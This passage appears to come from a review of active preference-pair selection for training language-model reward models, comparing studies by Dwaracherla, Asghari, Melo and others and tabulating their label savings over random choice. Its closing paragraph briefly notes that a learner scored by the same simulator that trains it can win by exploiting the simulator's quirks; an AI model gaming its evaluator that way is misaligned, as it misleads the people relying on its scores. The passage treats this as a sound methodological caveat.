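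The experiment therefore provides good evidence against using this rule by default with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one active method, so they didn't test information gain, ensemble disagreement or D-optimal design. They suggest that random pairs do well because the current model's responses are already varied and relevant. This could weaken other rules too, but they didn't measure by how much.

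### Selection among many fresh responses

The largest reported gains come from experiments where the learner chooses among many responses to each prompt. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Nano write 100 responses per prompt. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated a person's answers, with enough noise that it would give the same answer twice only 62% of the time.

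Their best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws one reward network from an ensemble of ten and takes the response it scores highest, then draws again until a network scores a different response highest. The simulated person compares the two responses. Like the methods that query plausibly optimal policies, this concentrates questions on responses that might be the best.

The random baseline compared two responses drawn directly from Gemini Nano. After 30,000 such comparisons, it performed as well as double Thompson sampling did after about a tenth as many. Ensemble disagreement did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses whether or not comparing them would help identify good ones.

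Their ensemble avoided some of the problem that Gleave and Irving describe. The members' predictions stayed varied because each member had its own small network on top of a shared, frozen language model, and training pulled each network back towards its own random starting weights.

A later Google DeepMind project, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), trained the language model as well as the reward model. It used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts. For each prompt, the current language model wrote 16 responses, and the learner selected the pair on which 100 small networks disagreed most. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the preference between the two responses, and the learner updated the language model and its own reward model after every 64 preferences.

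In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A random baseline will sometimes select low-disagreement pairs like the first for labeling.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the active selection method matched standard offline training with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction in labels comes from updating the models throughout training, since the offline version compared only the starting model's responses. An online version that also updated continuously, but chose two of the 16 responses at random, is a fairer test of selection. Active selection beat this version too, so selection helped, but the tenfold figure doesn't measure its separate contribution.

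Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels chosen by their method would match a billion labels in offline training. This thousandfold gain is much less certain than the tenfold one because it comes from extending a fitted curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times the 200,000 used in the experiment.

They put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times, with a narrower range of prompts. That work includes a method by Das and colleagues and another by Mehta and colleagues. Melo and colleagues describe the Mehta method as generating one response to make the comparison as uncertain as possible.

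### Why the results disagree

| Study | Source of pairs | Selection rule | Outcome | Compared with random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gleave and Irving | Fixed | Disagreement | Accuracy on human choices | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed | Information gain | Likelihood of human choices | No gain on Reddit |
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed | Information gain and varied prompts | Likelihood of human choices | 33% fewer labels on Reddit |
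| Muldrew and colleagues | Fresh | Largest margin | Win rate | 1 to 6 points higher on average |
| Oh and colleagues | Fresh | Entropy, then margin | Win rate and benchmarks | Higher win rate in 10 of 27 cases |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Fresh | Double Thompson sampling | Win rate, best of 100 | About 90% fewer labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Fresh | Disagreement | Win rate | Higher |

Both fixed and fresh pairs have produced gains and failures, so the source of the pairs doesn't explain the conflicting results by itself. Fresh responses also help random choice. As the language model improves, random pairs increasingly consist of good responses, so the learner uses fewer labels on bad ones. This improvement may also explain why selecting pairs by disagreement worked for Asghari and colleagues but fell behind in the earlier Gemini experiment, where the model writing the responses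 never changed.

The selection rule explains more of the difference in results. On the same Reddit dataset, information gain failed alone but worked when combined with varied prompts. With the same Gemini responses, double Thompson sampling eventually did far better than disagreement. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the largest-margin rule did worse than D-optimal design. One rule's failure is therefore weak evidence against the others.

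The strength of the random baseline also varied. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether the learned reward could pick out the best of 100 responses. A random pair from those 100 includes the best one only 2% of the time, which leaves active selection a lot of room to improve on random choice. Oh and colleagues used about as many labels as they had prompts, so random choice could cover most of the prompts, and by the earlier headroom calculation selection has less to gain. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, with more than 20,000 prompts available.

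Random choice is also weaker when a few items recur in many comparisons. In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) try to learn which language model is best for each prompt. On three benchmark datasets, choosing pairs of models based on current uncertainty took fewer comparisons than choosing them uniformly at random. An active learner can stop comparing a model on the kinds of prompt where it is clearly worse than the rest, while a uniform learner keeps comparing it. The aim was to choose among existing models, so the result doesn't show that active selection helps to train one.

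Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Gleave and Irving, as well as Melo and colleagues, tested predictions of real people's choices, and the largest saving on the dataset used for training was a third. The tenfold savings come from tests with simulated people who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learner assumes. The same simulator also scores the final results, so a learner can do well by picking up its quirks. In their simulated tests, Dwaracherla and colleagues never changed the language model, so it couldn't collapse into empty responses. Asghari and colleagues did change the language model, but measured its progress only by win rates from the simulator used to train it.
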